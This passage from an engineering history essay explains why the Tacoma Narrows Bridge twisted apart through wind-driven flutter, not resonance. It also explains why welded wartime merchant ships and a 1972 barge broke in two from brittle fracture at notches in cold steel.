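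The engineers had already worked out that the bridge's vertical motion was self-limiting, according to *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes for a mathematics course. They were right, and investigators later found no sign that this motion had damaged the structure. But the engineers could learn little from four months of vertical motion about what would happen if the deck began to twist.

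Other new bridges had similar troubles. *Nonlinearity in oscillating bridges* (Gazzola, 2013) describes two from 1939. Wind moved the roadway of the Deer Isle Bridge in Maine during construction, so engineers added diagonal stays before it was finished. They also added stays and friction dampers to the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge in New York, and in 1946 they added trusses above its plate girders. Neither bridge fell, so it was natural to see the motion at Tacoma as a nuisance that engineers could cure.

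The Washington Toll Bridge Authority hired Burt Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, to measure the motion and find a way to stop it. Engineers tied down the plate girders, ran inclined stays between the cables and the girders at mid-span, and installed hydraulic dampers. The dampers worked less well than on other bridges, and the stays slipped. On 1 November one cable snapped in high winds and the galloping resumed, according to Live Science's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapses, forcing a complete rethink in structural engineering*.

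Meanwhile, Farquharson's team was testing models. It finished on 2 November and found that wind from the side could make the bridge twist. The team proposed either cutting holes in the girders or fitting curved deflectors to smooth the flow of air around them. The authority approved the deflectors. The team expected the first deflectors to make the bridge safe within 10 days and the whole job to take 45.

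The bridge fell five days after the tests ended. Early on 7 November the wind was a steady 38 mph, and by 10 a.m. it had reached 42. Farquharson, who was on the bridge with a camera, a stopwatch and a surveyor's instrument, saw the deck moving up and down about 38 times a minute. The engineer Frank Griggs wrote in STRUCTURE magazine in 2022 that the total movement was 3 feet.

Shortly after 10 a.m. the deck's motion changed to a twist about its centre line, at about 14 cycles a minute. The two halves of the span twisted in opposite directions, with a still point at mid-span. The roadway tilted as much as 45 degrees each way. At that angle, each edge of the 39-foot-wide deck rose and fell through about 28 feet.

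Officials closed the bridge. Three people crawled to safety from two cars, leaving behind a dog, the only casualty. At 11:02 a 600-foot section of roadway fell into the water, and most of the rest of the main span followed about six minutes later, according to Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015) in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*. They also found that the familiar videos show the twisting 50 per cent too fast, because the technicians who converted the film misjudged the camera's speed. Farquharson timed the last oscillations with a stopwatch at 12 cycles a minute, compared with 18 in the videos.

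### How a twisting deck draws energy from the wind

A 42 mph wind exerts about an eighth of the steady pressure of a 120 mph wind. The wind destroyed the bridge because it did a little work on the deck in each oscillation, and the energy built up.

Suppose a small disturbance lifts the upwind edge of the deck. The air separates from the top of the solid girder on that side and forms a vortex above the deck, where its low pressure pulls upwards. The cables and the weight of the deck then bring the raised edge back down, so the downwind edge rises. If the vortex has drifted to the downwind side by then, it pulls that edge up as the edge rises. When the deck tilts the other way, the same thing happens underneath.

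The vortices add energy to the twisting only when they push the deck in the direction it is already moving, which depends on how fast they cross it. In a light wind, they cross too slowly and push against the motion, so the wind tends to reduce the twisting. In a stronger wind, they cross fast enough to increase it.

This leads to a simple equation. Let θ be the angle of the deck from horizontal, θ' the speed at which it is twisting and θ'' the rate at which that speed changes. In still air:

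θ'' + bθ' + ω²θ = 0

The term bθ' is the structural damping, the friction in the joints and steel that slowly uses up the energy of the motion. The term ω²θ is the deck's tendency to return to level, where ω is the deck's natural frequency in radians per second.

The wind adds a force that depends on the motion. MIT OpenCourseWare writes it as a₀θ + a₁θ'. The first part slightly changes the frequency, and at Tacoma it was small enough to ignore. Moving the second part to the left-hand side gives:

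θ'' + (b − a₁)θ' + ω²θ = 0

The solution is:

θ = A e^((a₁ − b)t/2) cos(ωt − φ)

Here t is time, and A and φ depend on how the motion started. The cosine describes the back-and-forth twisting, and the exponential determines whether the twisting grows or dies away.

In a light wind, a₁ is negative, so the wind adds to the damping. As the wind strengthens, a₁ becomes positive. At a critical speed it equals b, and the wind supplies as much energy as friction removes. Above that speed, the net damping, b − a₁, is negative and any small twist grows. The critical speed for the Tacoma deck was about 40 mph.

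Engineers usually express damping as a percentage, 100 × (b − a₁)/(2ω). At zero, the motion continues unchanged. Suppose, for illustration, that the wind reduces a deck's net damping to minus 2 per cent and the deck twists 14 times a minute. Each cycle then multiplies the amplitude by e^(2π × 0.02), or about 1.13, and each minute multiplies it by about 5.8. A twist of 1 degree would reach 45 degrees in a little over two minutes. With net damping of plus 2 per cent, the same twist would shrink to about a sixth of its size each minute.

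The equation describes only small motions. When a real deck twists to 45 degrees, the wind acts on it quite differently, and the twisting levels off. The Tacoma deck twisted violently for about an hour, or roughly 800 cycles, before it broke.

More damping, a stiffer deck or a different deck shape can help. More damping increases b. A stiffer deck twists faster, so the vortices must cross it more quickly to keep in step, which raises the critical speed. A different shape changes a₁. Dampers, stays and deflectors correspond to these three changes, so the Tacoma engineers' approach was sensible.

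The deck was too flexible and poorly shaped. In Arioli and Gazzola's model, the deck's own resistance to twisting is about one eight-thousandth of the resistance the cables supply. Scanlan identifies the shape as a problem. The flat roadway and the two solid girders beside it formed a squat, very wide H in cross-section, and the deck's leading edge readily produced vortices.

Modern engineers measure the effect represented by a₁ by testing a model in a wind tunnel, and express it as a number called A₂*. *Framework for a simulation-based aerodynamic shape optimization of bridge decks* (2022) relates torsional flutter (flutter in twisting) to a positive value of A₂* and treats it as a risk mainly for deep or blunt decks. Streamlined decks usually flutter with vertical and twisting motions combined.

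### Why it was not resonance

Many textbooks have presented the collapse as an example of resonance. Resonance happens when an outside force repeats at an object's natural frequency, as when someone pushes a child on a swing at the right moments. Olson and colleagues trace this explanation to a *New York Times* article of 9 November 1940, which compared the bridge to a pendulum struck by well-timed taps. A popular physics-class film and a leading 1960s textbook repeated it.

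Resonance requires an outside force that matches the rhythm of the deck's twisting, and nobody has found one. Wind gusts are irregular, but a gust would have had to arrive about every five seconds for an hour to keep the deck twisting.

Vortex shedding is a more plausible candidate because it has a regular rhythm. For a blunt object, its frequency is roughly SU/D, where U is the wind speed, D is the object's height and S is a constant that depends on its shape. With S = 0.11, a wind of 42 mph (62 feet per second) and an 8-foot girder, this gives about 0.85 cycles a second, or 51 a minute. Published estimates usually round this to one cycle a second. The deck was twisting at 12 to 14 cycles a minute, about a quarter of the calculated rate.

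Billah and Scanlan, in *Resonance, Tacoma Narrows bridge failure, and undergraduate physics textbooks* (1991), argued on these grounds that the bridge's motion was self-excited, meaning that the wind supplied the energy but the deck's own movement set the rhythm. The twisting produced the vortices that formed in step with it.

Resonance is strongest at one wind speed and weaker above it, so a bridge that oscillates at 30 mph may be steady at 40. But flutter becomes more severe as the wind rises above the critical speed. An engineer who mistook flutter for resonance might expect a stronger wind to stop the motion.

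Green and Unruh reach a similar conclusion in *Tacoma Bridge Failure* (2004) and call the evidence for negative damping abundant. The textbooks were partly right, because the summer's vertical motion probably did involve vortices in step with a natural frequency, but that motion did not bring the bridge down.

### What started the twisting?

Flutter explains why the twisting grew, but engineers and mathematicians still disagree about why it began when it did. Farquharson said the motion changed from nine or ten waves to two almost instantly, with no stages in between.

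The first official explanation came from three engineers appointed by the federal government: Othmar Ammann, who had designed the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge; the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán; and Glenn Woodruff. In *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (1941), they wrote that it was reasonably certain that the first part to fail was the metal band that held the mid-span stays to the north cable. When the band slipped, it probably started the twisting.

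The geometry supports this explanation. When the two halves of a span twist in opposite directions, each main cable has to shift lengthwise relative to the deck at mid-span. The stays resisted that shift, so the loss of one would have freed the deck to twist in the way Farquharson saw. WSDOT reports more than 350 broken wires on the north cable where the band had worked loose. But this damage does not establish that the band slipped before the twisting began, because violent twisting could also have made it slip.

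Some mathematicians look for the cause in the structure as a whole. When a suspension bridge moves a lot, the pull of its cables is no longer proportional to the movement, as it would be in a simple spring. *A qualitative explanation of the origin of torsional instability in suspension bridges* (2014), by Berchio and Gazzola, cites calculations by the mathematician Joseph McKenna in which twisting appears suddenly once the hangers go slack. But according to Arioli and Gazzola, the 1941 report said the hangers went slack after the large twisting motions began, which is a difficulty for this explanation.

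Arioli and Gazzola use a model with no wind or friction, in which the hangers never go slack. They start the model bridge in a steady up-and-down motion, add a tiny twist and calculate whether the twist grows. It grows only when the amplitude of the vertical motion is above a threshold, because energy then moves from the vertical motion into twisting. *The role of aerodynamic forces in a mathematical model for suspension bridges* (2014), which uses a related model, reports that adding aerodynamic forces does not change the threshold.

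Eldridge testified that the vertical motion on the morning of the collapse was considerably less than on many earlier days, so the size of the motion alone could not have been the trigger. The model accounts for this because the movement needed for a twist to grow depends on the number of waves along the span. The total movement has to reach about 10 metres with two waves but only 3.8 metres with nine, and the twist grows faster with nine. The calculated rate of vertical motion at the nine-wave threshold is 38 cycles a minute, close to the observed rate.

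The amplitude does not fit as well. Arioli and Gazzola consider a movement of about 4 metres (13 feet) consistent with the film and the 1941 report. But according to Griggs, Farquharson saw 3 feet of vertical motion before the twisting began, which is less than a quarter of the threshold. Unless that figure is badly wrong, the mechanism could have contributed to the change but probably did not cause it alone. A model without wind also cannot explain how the bridge kept twisting for an hour while friction used up its energy.

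The slipped band seems to explain the timing better, though nobody can prove it. McKenna and other critics of Billah and Scanlan object that their account explains how small twists grew but not how large vertical waves turned into large twists. The objection is fair, but it concerns the trigger. Above the critical wind speed, almost any disturbance would have been enough to start the twisting, so whatever the trigger, a designer would have had to keep the critical speed well above any wind likely at the site.

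### What the 1941 board concluded

The board first concluded that Moisseiff had designed the bridge well, and its builders had built it well, to resist "all static forces, including wind, usually considered" in similar bridges. It found the materials and workmanship excellent, and blamed the oscillations on the bridge's flexibility, which was far greater than that of any other long suspension bridge. It also stated that the usual tests of rigidity under static forces do not necessarily apply to dynamic forces.

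The board did not blame the two federal agencies that had paid for the bridge and reviewed its design, the Public Works Administration and the Reconstruction Finance Corporation. It found them entirely justified in assuming, from the consultants' experience and reputation, that there was "no possible question as to the adequacy of the design". In effect, the review had rested on the designer's standing, even though one consulting engineer had questioned the bridge's narrow width before construction. Moisseiff said he was "completely at a loss to explain the collapse". Eldridge, whose trusses Moisseiff had replaced, blamed only the designers.

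The report was less definite about the wind. The board attributed the vertical motion to turbulence and saw no convincing evidence of aerodynamic instability in it, but said that at higher wind speeds the twisting, once started, tended to grow.

The same report contained the evidence for that. Louis Dunn of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) had put a model of a short section of the deck in a wind tunnel, set it twisting, and measured its damping. As the wind speed rose, the damping fell and then turned negative, as a₁ does in the flutter equation. Scanlan considers the 1941 report the most accurate account of the collapse, and suggests that the resonance story survived because too few people read the report.

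The board also doubted that the remedies would have saved the bridge. It thought stays of any kind would probably not have made up for such extreme flexibility. The evidence on streamlining was inconclusive, and some suggested that smoothing the girders would have made the deck less stable in twisting. This casts doubt on the hope that the deflectors would have made the bridge safe within 10 days.

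WSDOT reports that leading bridge engineers who have studied Eldridge's design think it would still be standing. This is plausible for the wind of 7 November, because the Golden Gate Bridge, with a truss of the same depth and a much longer span, has withstood winds of about 75 mph without structural damage. But nobody built Eldridge's bridge, and later tests on the Golden Gate suggest that a deep truss did not guarantee protection from flutter in every wind.

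### The replacement

According to *Aerodynamic Stability of Suspension Bridges* (1955), the Commissioner of Public Roads set up an advisory board in 1942, at the request of bridge engineers, to study the problem. Theory was of limited use at first. In 1948 Friedrich Bleich, a professor at Columbia University, analysed the collapse using equations for flutter in aircraft wings. Scanlan calls this a clear misapplication, because those equations assume smooth flow around a thin wing, while air separates from a blunt bridge deck in large swirls. Engineers had to measure the forces on models instead.

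Farquharson led the tests for the new bridge, which opened on the same site in October 1950. Wind blowing at an angle could make a deck less stable, so the team checked early on whether it did so at the Narrows. They hung smoke bombs under the cables left from the old bridge, set them off together and filmed the smoke. It drifted almost horizontally, but the designers still required the new deck to be stable in winds of up to 118 mph at any angle up to 15 degrees.

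The team tested 76 deck sections before one met this very demanding standard, according to Irwin, Stoyanoff and colleagues (2005) in *Tacoma Narrows 50 years later*. The chosen deck is 60 feet wide and has open trusses 33 feet deep. Three rows of gratings in the roadway let air through, which reduces the pressure difference between the top and bottom of the deck. The span is the same length as the original, but it is now about 85 times the deck's depth instead of 350, and 47 times its width instead of 72.

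For a given shape, the critical wind speed is roughly proportional to the deck's width multiplied by its twisting frequency. The old deck was 39 feet wide and twisted about 14 times a minute, while its replacement is 60 feet wide and twists about 20 times a minute. These changes alone would have raised the critical speed from about 40 mph to nearly 90. The trusses and gratings raised it further. Before the state built a second bridge alongside, Irwin and colleagues tested a model of the replacement deck and saw no flutter at speeds equivalent to 140 mph in a horizontal wind.

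The state also wanted to cover the gratings to make better use of the roadway. Irwin and colleagues found that this would lower the critical speed, but that the bridge would still be stable if its twisting frequency was high enough. Heavy logging trucks kept shaking the deck, so they could not measure the frequency in ordinary traffic. They closed the bridge at night, hung a 1,315 kg weight from a forklift truck and swung it from side to side, adjusting the length of the chain until the swing matched the deck's twisting frequency and produced true resonance. The frequency was 0.33 cycles a second, high enough for the state to cover the gratings safely.

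## Why did welded merchant ships break in two?

Welded merchant ships broke in two because cold weather made their steel brittle, and a crack that began at a sharp corner or a faulty weld could then run through the hull. In a riveted ship, a crack usually stopped at the edge of a plate, but welding turned the plates into one continuous piece of metal. The steel met its specifications, but they did not require a test of how easily cracks could spread through it.

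The Tacoma Narrows Bridge was one of a kind, but American shipyards built thousands of similar welded ships in a few years. Engineers could count the failures, cut samples from dozens of broken hulls and see how well their repairs worked.

### An old design with a new kind of joint

The Liberty ship was the main cargo ship of the wartime programme. *Investigation of the National Defense Program* (1944), a report by the US Senate's Truman Committee, traces its design to an old British tramp steamer with a riveted hull. The biggest change was to weld the hull instead. The first Liberty ship took 244 days from the laying of its keel to delivery. By 1944 the average was about 42 days, and one yard had finished a ship in eight. The programme also produced 530 T2 oil tankers, according to *Schenectady T2 tanker*, a case history from TWI, a British welding research organisation.

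Welding saved time and steel. Riveted plates have to overlap so that the rivets can pass through both, but welded plates can meet edge to edge, and the weight saved could be used for cargo. New yards did not need most of the compressors, hoses and pneumatic tools used for riveting. Workers could also weld large sections in a workshop and join them on the slipway.

Large welded hulls had little precedent, however. In April 1943 the Secretary of the Navy set up a board to investigate failures in welded merchant ships, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Proceedings of the Merchant Marine Council* printed its interim report in 1944. According to the board, merchant shipbuilders had welded almost nothing but small ships and barges until about 1936, and the welding of large ships was still not widespread when the war began. The classification societies and the government's Bureau of Marine Inspection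 and Navigation nevertheless concluded that there was enough experience with welded hulls to extend the practice "without undue risk". They had long experience of large riveted hulls and some of small welded ones, but little of large welded ones.

Welded ships were built with steel that shipbuilders knew to be acceptable for riveted hulls. They also kept the sharp corners that riveted ships had at cargo hatches and other deck openings. Designers of riveted ships already considered it good practice to soften square corners, but the board found that this mattered even more in welded ships.

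Haste made the problem worse. Early in the war the yards generally ignored planned welding sequences that slowed production, and they never had enough competent supervisors and inspectors. Some welded hulls cracked before they were launched, which riveted hulls did not do.

### The tanker that broke at its dock

At 11 p.m. on 16 January 1943, the hull of the new T2 tanker *Schenectady* split across the middle at its builder's dock in Portland, Oregon, with a bang that people heard a mile away. The ship had completed its sea trials a few days earlier. The water was still, the wind was light and the air was at about −3°C. The fracture ran through the deck, the sides and the internal walls, leaving only the bottom plating intact. The ship folded there, and its middle rose clear of the water.

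A ship behaves like a long beam. If most of the weight is near the ends, the water pushes the middle up, the ends droop and the deck stretches. Engineers call this hogging. The *Schenectady* had no cargo, and most of the weight on board was fuel and water towards the bow and stern.

Even so, the *Schenectady* broke in harbour at a lower stress than cargo ships had to bear at sea. TWI puts the calculated stress in its deck at 68 MPa (about 9,900 lb per square inch), while the board's interim report gives 10,700 lb per square inch (74 MPa). The board calculated that the deck of the *Samuel Dexter*, a Liberty ship, would bear 16,700 lb per square inch (115 MPa) on a standard wave.

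An error in the usual method of calculation was unlikely. Engineers bent five ships, including a T2 tanker, by shifting the weight in them, and measured how far the steel stretched. The measurements agreed with the calculations.

The fracture had begun at a defective weld in the deck, where a design detail already concentrated stress. In March a sister ship, the *Esso Manhattan*, broke in two off New York, again at a bad weld. The ship's steel also met existing standards, but impact tests showed that much of it was sensitive to notches and low temperatures.

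### Why cold steel snaps

Steel consists of small crystals. Under enough stress, either layers of atoms slide over one another and the metal stretches, or the crystals split apart and the metal breaks. The stress needed for sliding rises as steel gets colder, while the stress needed for splitting changes much less. Warm steel therefore stretches first, but in cold steel the crystals may split before much sliding occurs. This change happens over a range of temperatures and is called the ductile-to-brittle transition.

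A notch raises the temperature at which steel changes from ductile to brittle. A notch here means any abrupt break in the shape or soundness of the metal, such as a hatch corner, a gap in a weld or an existing crack. It concentrates stress, and the surrounding metal keeps the metal at the notch's tip from thinning sideways as it stretches. Sliding then needs a higher stress, which makes splitting more likely. Thick plates and sudden loads have a similar effect.

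The ordinary test of steel missed the problem because engineers slowly pulled a smooth bar in a warm laboratory until it broke. Ship steel stretched a good deal in this test, and designers expected it to do the same at a hatch corner, as the metal at the Comet's window corners later did under de Havilland's overload. But when the steel was cold, it could crack at the hatch corner instead.

The Charpy test is better suited to the problem. An engineer cuts a V-shaped notch in a small steel bar, cools it to a chosen temperature and breaks it with a single blow from a heavy pendulum. Tough steel absorbs far more of the pendulum's energy than brittle steel does. Repeating the test at several temperatures shows that the steel absorbs less energy as it gets colder.

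### Tests on broken plates

In November 1943 the Coast Guard ordered that samples of fractured plate from ship repairs be sent to the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. *Investigation of Fractured Steel Plates Removed from Welded Ships* (Williams and Ellinger, 1949) describes tests on plates from 48 ships. Most of the ships were less than three years old when they cracked, though one had been afloat only a minute and another more than 17 years.

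All the fractures began at a notch. Investigators could trace each one to its origin because marks on the broken edges pointed back to it like arrowheads. Most of the fractures happened at temperatures between 30 and 40°F (about −1 to 4°C), and none was known to have begun above 56°F (13°C).

The chemical composition of the plates and their strength in the ordinary pulling test had no obvious connection with the fractures. The Charpy results did. Williams and Ellinger defined a plate's transition temperature as the one at which a Charpy specimen absorbed 15 foot-pounds (20 joules). They then compared plates in which a fracture had begun with plates in which one had stopped:

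| Average result | Fracture began here | Fracture stopped here |
|---|---|---|
| Transition temperature, plates under ¾ inch thick | 112°F (44°C) | 53°F (12°C) |
| Energy absorbed at the temperature of the failure, plates under ¾ inch thick | 5.9 foot-pounds | 12.2 foot-pounds |
| Energy absorbed at the temperature of the failure, thicker plates | 7.0 foot-pounds | 11.0 foot-pounds |

The ranges overlapped, and the investigators did not know how large the loads on each plate had been. But the difference appeared in both thin and thick plates, and a fracture in one ship was close to a controlled experiment. It started in a faulty weld between two plates, turned into the more brittle one, and ran through it almost parallel to the weld, one to three inches away. The other plate, which had the lowest transition temperature of any the bureau tested, did not break.

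Both the welding and the steel contributed to the fractures. According to TWI, half of the fractures in T2 tankers began in welds that were not at a discontinuity in the design, so poor workmanship clearly mattered. Williams and Ellinger studied a more varied sample of ships and found that most fractures began at structural notches where welding was not the main factor. But whatever started a crack, the steel largely determined whether it spread. The bureau had told the Coast Guard as early as May 1943 that the steel was not unusual, since most hot-rolled steels are sensitive to notches at low temperatures.

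In Britain, the Cambridge metallurgist Constance Tipper also studied the wartime fractures. Her tests suggested that ship steel became brittle below a critical temperature, and that the fractures were therefore due to the steel rather than to welding in itself.

The season of the failures also fits this explanation. Of 679 casualties to welded ships reported by May 1944, 424 happened between December and March, according to the Senate Special Committee. But winter brings storms as well as cold, so the *Schenectady*, which broke in still water, is better evidence for the effect of cold than this count.

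### How long a crack can the steel bear?

Engineers now describe the severity of a crack by a quantity called K:

K = σ√(πa)

Here σ is the stress in the plate away from the crack, and a is half the length of a crack that goes right through a wide plate. For a crack that starts at the edge of a plate, a is roughly its whole length. The formula for fatigue in the Comet's skin used the change in K during each cycle. Brittle fracture begins when K reaches a critical value, called the toughness of the steel. Rearranging the formula gives the largest crack that the steel can bear:

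a = (toughness/σ)²/π

If the toughness is 50 MPa√m, a plate at the *Schenectady*'s stress of 68 MPa could hold a crack up to 34 cm long without breaking. At a corner that triples the stress to 204 MPa, the longest safe crack is nine times shorter, about 3.8 cm.

The figure of 50 is a round number, and the real toughness of cold ship steel may have been lower. In its *Marine Casualty Report* (1973) on a barge that broke in 1972, the National Transportation Safety Board used fracture theory to estimate that the original crack could have been less than an eighth of an inch (3 mm) long, at a stress of nearly 40,000 lb per square inch (276 MPa). Putting those numbers into the formula for an edge crack gives a toughness of about 28 MPa√m at most. This is only an estimate, because the board inferred the size of the crack rather than seeing it. With 28 in place of 50, a falls to about 5 cm in the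 plain deck and 6 mm at the corner.

These results are rough. Williams and Ellinger describe inch-long (25 mm) cracks at the corners of ladder openings in a Liberty ship, which repairers found before the cracks had run further. By the formula, cracks of that length should already have run. The stress at a corner falls quickly with distance, as it does beside a hole in a plate, so a calculation that applies the peak stress to the whole crack overestimates the risk that it will run. The steel may also never have been cold enough for the cracks to run.

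Steel becomes less tough as it cools, so a crack that is harmless in warm conditions can cause a fracture in cold ones. The tanker *Capitan* broke in two in December 1948 while being towed from Savannah to Baltimore. *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan* (Williams and Meyerson, 1949) traced the fracture to a reinforcing bar along the top edge of the hull. The bar had bent earlier, probably against something like a mooring post, and small cracks had formed. Corrosion in the cracks showed that they had been there for a considerable time.

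The air temperature fell from 69°F (21°C) at noon to 34°F (1°C) at midnight, when the ship broke. The sea stayed at about 78°F (26°C), so the cold air also put the exposed top of the hull under extra tension, because the rest of the hull kept it from shrinking freely. Cold air, rough seas and an old crack had coincided. The workmanship met prevailing standards, and the investigators knew of nothing the crew could have done to foresee or prevent the break.

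### Why rivets had stopped the cracks

A running crack is hard to stop because K grows with the length of the crack, even if the stress stays the same. At 68 MPa, a crack two metres long has a K of about 120 MPa√m, so steel able to stop it would need more than twice the toughness of 50 MPa√m in the example. The National Transportation Safety Board reported that such a crack moves at thousands of feet per second and can keep going at a quarter of the stress at which the steel begins to stretch permanently. For steel that begins to stretch permanently at 40,000 lb per square inch, a quarter is 10,000 lb per square inch, very close to the calculated stress in the *Schenectady*'s deck.

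In a riveted hull, a crack that reaches the edge of a plate has to start again in the next one. The Senate Special Committee compared a riveted ship to a patchwork quilt, in which a tear ends where one piece of cloth ends. A weld joins the metal of the two plates, so a crack can cross it. Almen (1953), in *Brittle Structural Failures With Emphasis on Welded Ships*, argued that welding had removed a structural advantage of riveting, and with it the designers' entire safety factor. Riveted joints can also slip a little, which may relieve the stress around them.

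Riveted ships had cracked as well. The Senate committee listed several, including the liners *Leviathan* and *Majestic*, which had cracks in their deck plating. In the welded ships, a small crack could sever the hull, which was new.

In heavy weather in January 1944, the deck of the *Samuel Dexter* cracked in four places, each exactly at a forward corner of one of two hatches. Three of the cracks crossed the deck and ran down the ship's sides, one to below the waterline. The crew watched the cracks open and close by an inch as the ship moved through the waves, and abandoned ship after three days because more bad weather was coming. The ship drifted ashore in the Hebrides.

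Loading also mattered. By April 1944, 20 ships had suffered a complete fracture of the strength deck, the main deck that resists bending. Sixteen were sailing in ballast, with water or other weight to steady them instead of a full cargo. This often left the hull hogged, or arched upward in the middle. Fifteen of the 20 were in heavy seas. But every ship must sometimes sail in ballast and meet heavy seas, so an adequate design has to survive both.

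### The fixes and their effect

Before the investigation was complete, the authorities improved the shape of hatch corners and other openings and issued instructions for distributing ballast better. Yards also took more care over the order of their welds, which reduced the number of cracks in ships still on the slipway.

The authorities also brought back some riveting, giving Liberty ships four riveted joints running lengthwise in the deck. In a ship already in service, workers could cut a long slot in the deck and cover it with a riveted strap. A crack running across the deck would stop when it reached the slot.

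Williams and Ellinger judged these crack arrestors "very effective" and concluded that the crack had been running mainly because the steel was brittle and the crack's tip acted as a notch that moved with it. If the hull had been failing because the broken plates no longer carried their share of the load, a narrow slot would not have saved it.

The government published the board's last report, dated 15 July 1946, as the U.S. Navy Department's *Final report of a Board of investigation* (1947). According to TWI, the board's totals were 4,694 welded ships, 970 of them with fractures. Cushing (2016), in *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality*, adds that 25 had a complete fracture of the strength deck or bottom, eight were lost at sea and 26 people died. A lecture transcript, *WWII Welded Merchant Vessel Structural Failures (Fleet-Wide)*, gives the same totals and divides the 25 into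 24 deck fractures and one bottom fracture. Four of the lost ships broke in two, and crews abandoned the other four after they cracked.

A comparison with the interim report gives some idea of whether the fixes worked:

| | To 1 April 1944 | Final report, 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Welded ships counted | 2,993 | 4,694 |
| Ships with fractures | 432 | 970 |
| Ships with a complete fracture of the deck or bottom | 20 | 25 |
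| Ships lost | 6 | 8 |
| People dead or missing | 10 | 26 |

In the first period, about one in 22 of the ships that cracked suffered a complete fracture, compared with about one in 108 of the 538 cracked ships added afterwards. The share of all ships with some fracture rose from 14 to 21 per cent, so cracks were still starting but far fewer crossed the whole hull. Crack arrestors would produce this pattern, whereas better hatch corners would mainly have reduced the number of cracks that started.

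The comparison is imperfect because the board may have counted minor cracks more thoroughly later on, and the end of the war reduced the number of ships that had to hold position in a convoy during a storm. The board credited the combined effect of repairs, new designs and better work in the yards, without measuring them separately.

The Mariners' Museum's *Brittle fracture when ships split in two* (2021) reports that 19 Liberty ships split in two, more than twice the board's figure for losses among welded ships of every type. Ships kept breaking after the board had finished, which may explain part of the gap. For example, the T2 tankers *Pendleton* and *Fort Mercer* broke up in the same storm in 1952.

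### The board's verdict

The board concluded that the fractures were caused by notches combined with steel that was sensitive to them at working temperatures. It found that the existing specifications were "not sufficiently selective" to keep such steel out. It judged the ships' overall strength satisfactory. The board had said in its interim report that the programme could not have built so many ships so quickly without welding.

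The welded merchant ships were strong enough by the measure designers then used. They exceeded internationally accepted standards, and overload did not break them. Their weakness was in how the steel behaved at a notch in the cold, which the standards did not cover. The bureau's report of June 1945 called ordinary pulling tests "wholly inadequate" for inspecting steel because they do not show this behavior.

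The board had a stake in its verdict, however. Its four members came from the Navy, the Coast Guard, the Maritime Commission, which had ordered the ships, and the American Bureau of Shipping, which had reviewed their design. Cushing, who quotes the verdict, was defending the reputation of the shipbuilder Henry Kaiser. But the numbers largely support the verdict. Eight losses among 4,694 ships is about one in 590, at a time when the Allies badly needed cargo space. As late as July 1942, enemy attacks had more than offset American production of merchant ships.

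The reliance on experience with riveted hulls is harder to excuse. The board admitted that this experience was "no reliable guide" to some effects in welded hulls, and welded bridges in Belgium had already cracked before the war. Designers could also have used rounded corners and a few riveted joints from the start, since neither required understanding the steel.

### A new barge with approved steel

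After the war, shipbuilders adopted tougher grades of steel, and the temperature at which a steel absorbs 15 foot-pounds in a Charpy impact test became a common reference point. Brittle fractures became rarer but did not end. TWI's *World Concord Tanker* describes an all-welded tanker, 199 m long, that broke in a gale off Wales in November 1954. Low toughness, moderately high stress and shock loading together caused the fracture, although the ship was carrying ballast as its builders recommended.

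In January 1972 the barge *I.O.S. 3301* arrived at Port Jefferson, New York, with petrol and furnace oil. It was 584 feet long and less than a year old, and the American Bureau of Shipping had approved its steel. The crew unloaded the cargo and put ballast in the ends so that the barge could turn in the shallow harbour. The air was 46°F (8°C) and the water was calm. As the crew took in the last mooring line, the barge broke almost completely in half.

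The Coast Guard mainly blamed the uneven distribution of weight on the barge, which had bent its hull upward in the middle. The National Transportation Safety Board disagreed because the calculated stress in the deck was 23,515 lb per square inch (162 MPa), below the allowable 24,600, and the barge could have expected similar stress in heavy seas. The safety board's argument is stronger, because a hull that breaks at a stress its design permits has a fault that better loading can make less likely to appear but cannot remove.

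The fracture began beneath one of two posts that held cargo-hose equipment. The post stood above the point where internal walls met the deck, and an extra plate welded beneath it made the stress concentration worse. Another fracture began under the second post. The designers, reviewers and inspectors had not identified either place as a dangerous notch, and they had no objective standard for doing so.

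The safety board also thought that stress left by the cooling welds had helped start the fracture, but the wartime board had concluded that such stress did not contribute materially to failures. Both could be right, since this stress is high only near a weld. It could help a small crack start but would have little effect on one already running across a deck.

The steel seemed safe by the Charpy test standard that came out of the wartime failures. Samples from the broken plates absorbed 15 foot-pounds at temperatures between −30 and 30°F (−34 and −1°C), all below the deck temperature that morning. But when the Naval Research Laboratory tore larger specimens, the results showed that the steel was not tough enough for the stress and temperature that morning. TWI explains that the 15-foot-pound figure had worked for wartime steels, but after steelmakers changed the alloying elements, grain size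 and heat treatment, the same danger point corresponded to a higher Charpy energy. The old figure could therefore make newer steel look safer than it was.

The barge even had crack arrestors, welded strips of a supposedly tougher grade of steel, which the rules by then allowed instead of riveted joints. But the permitted ranges for that grade and the surrounding steel overlapped so much that an arrestor plate could be more brittle than the plate next to it, as appears to have happened in the barge. The rules for ships required extra heat treatment for arrestor plates that thick, but they did not cover barges. The crack ran through the arrestors, down both sides and across nearly half of the bottom.

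According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the engineer who chose such plates, the authority that approved the design and the inspector who checked the vessel all did not know how tough the steel was. After the accident, the posts were removed and the barge received a loading manual, but its steel stayed the same. The safety board therefore asked the Coast Guard to determine the lowest temperature at which the barge could operate safely and tell its operators.

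## Were these mechanisms unknown, or known to somebody else?

Engineers somewhere knew about all three mechanisms before these failures. Wind had twisted suspension bridges to pieces in the nineteenth century, metallurgists had been breaking notched steel bars since about 1900, and railway engineers had been studying fatigue since the 1840s. The designers lacked either a reason to think the mechanism applied to their structure or a way to calculate when it would begin.

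Othmar Ammann, who helped investigate the Tacoma collapse, took a more forgiving view. According to STRUCTURE magazine, he wrote that neither theory nor experience is an adequate guide to a structure of a new size, so engineers must rely on judgement and accept some failures as "a price for human progress". Ammann was hardly neutral, because he had worked closely with Moisseiff and designed the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge, which also moved in the wind. But his description does fit parts of each case.

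### Four kinds of missing knowledge

"Nobody knew" can describe four different situations. Perhaps no one yet understands the physics. People in another field, or in an earlier generation, may understand it. The design team may know an awkward fact but believe its margins cover it. Or a reviewer may raise a doubt that others set aside. More reading helps only if somebody has already written the answer down.

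| What was missing | Tacoma Narrows | Welded ships | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics nobody understood | How wind pushes on a blunt deck as it twists | How long a crack a cold plate can bear | How much an early overload lengthens a cabin's life |
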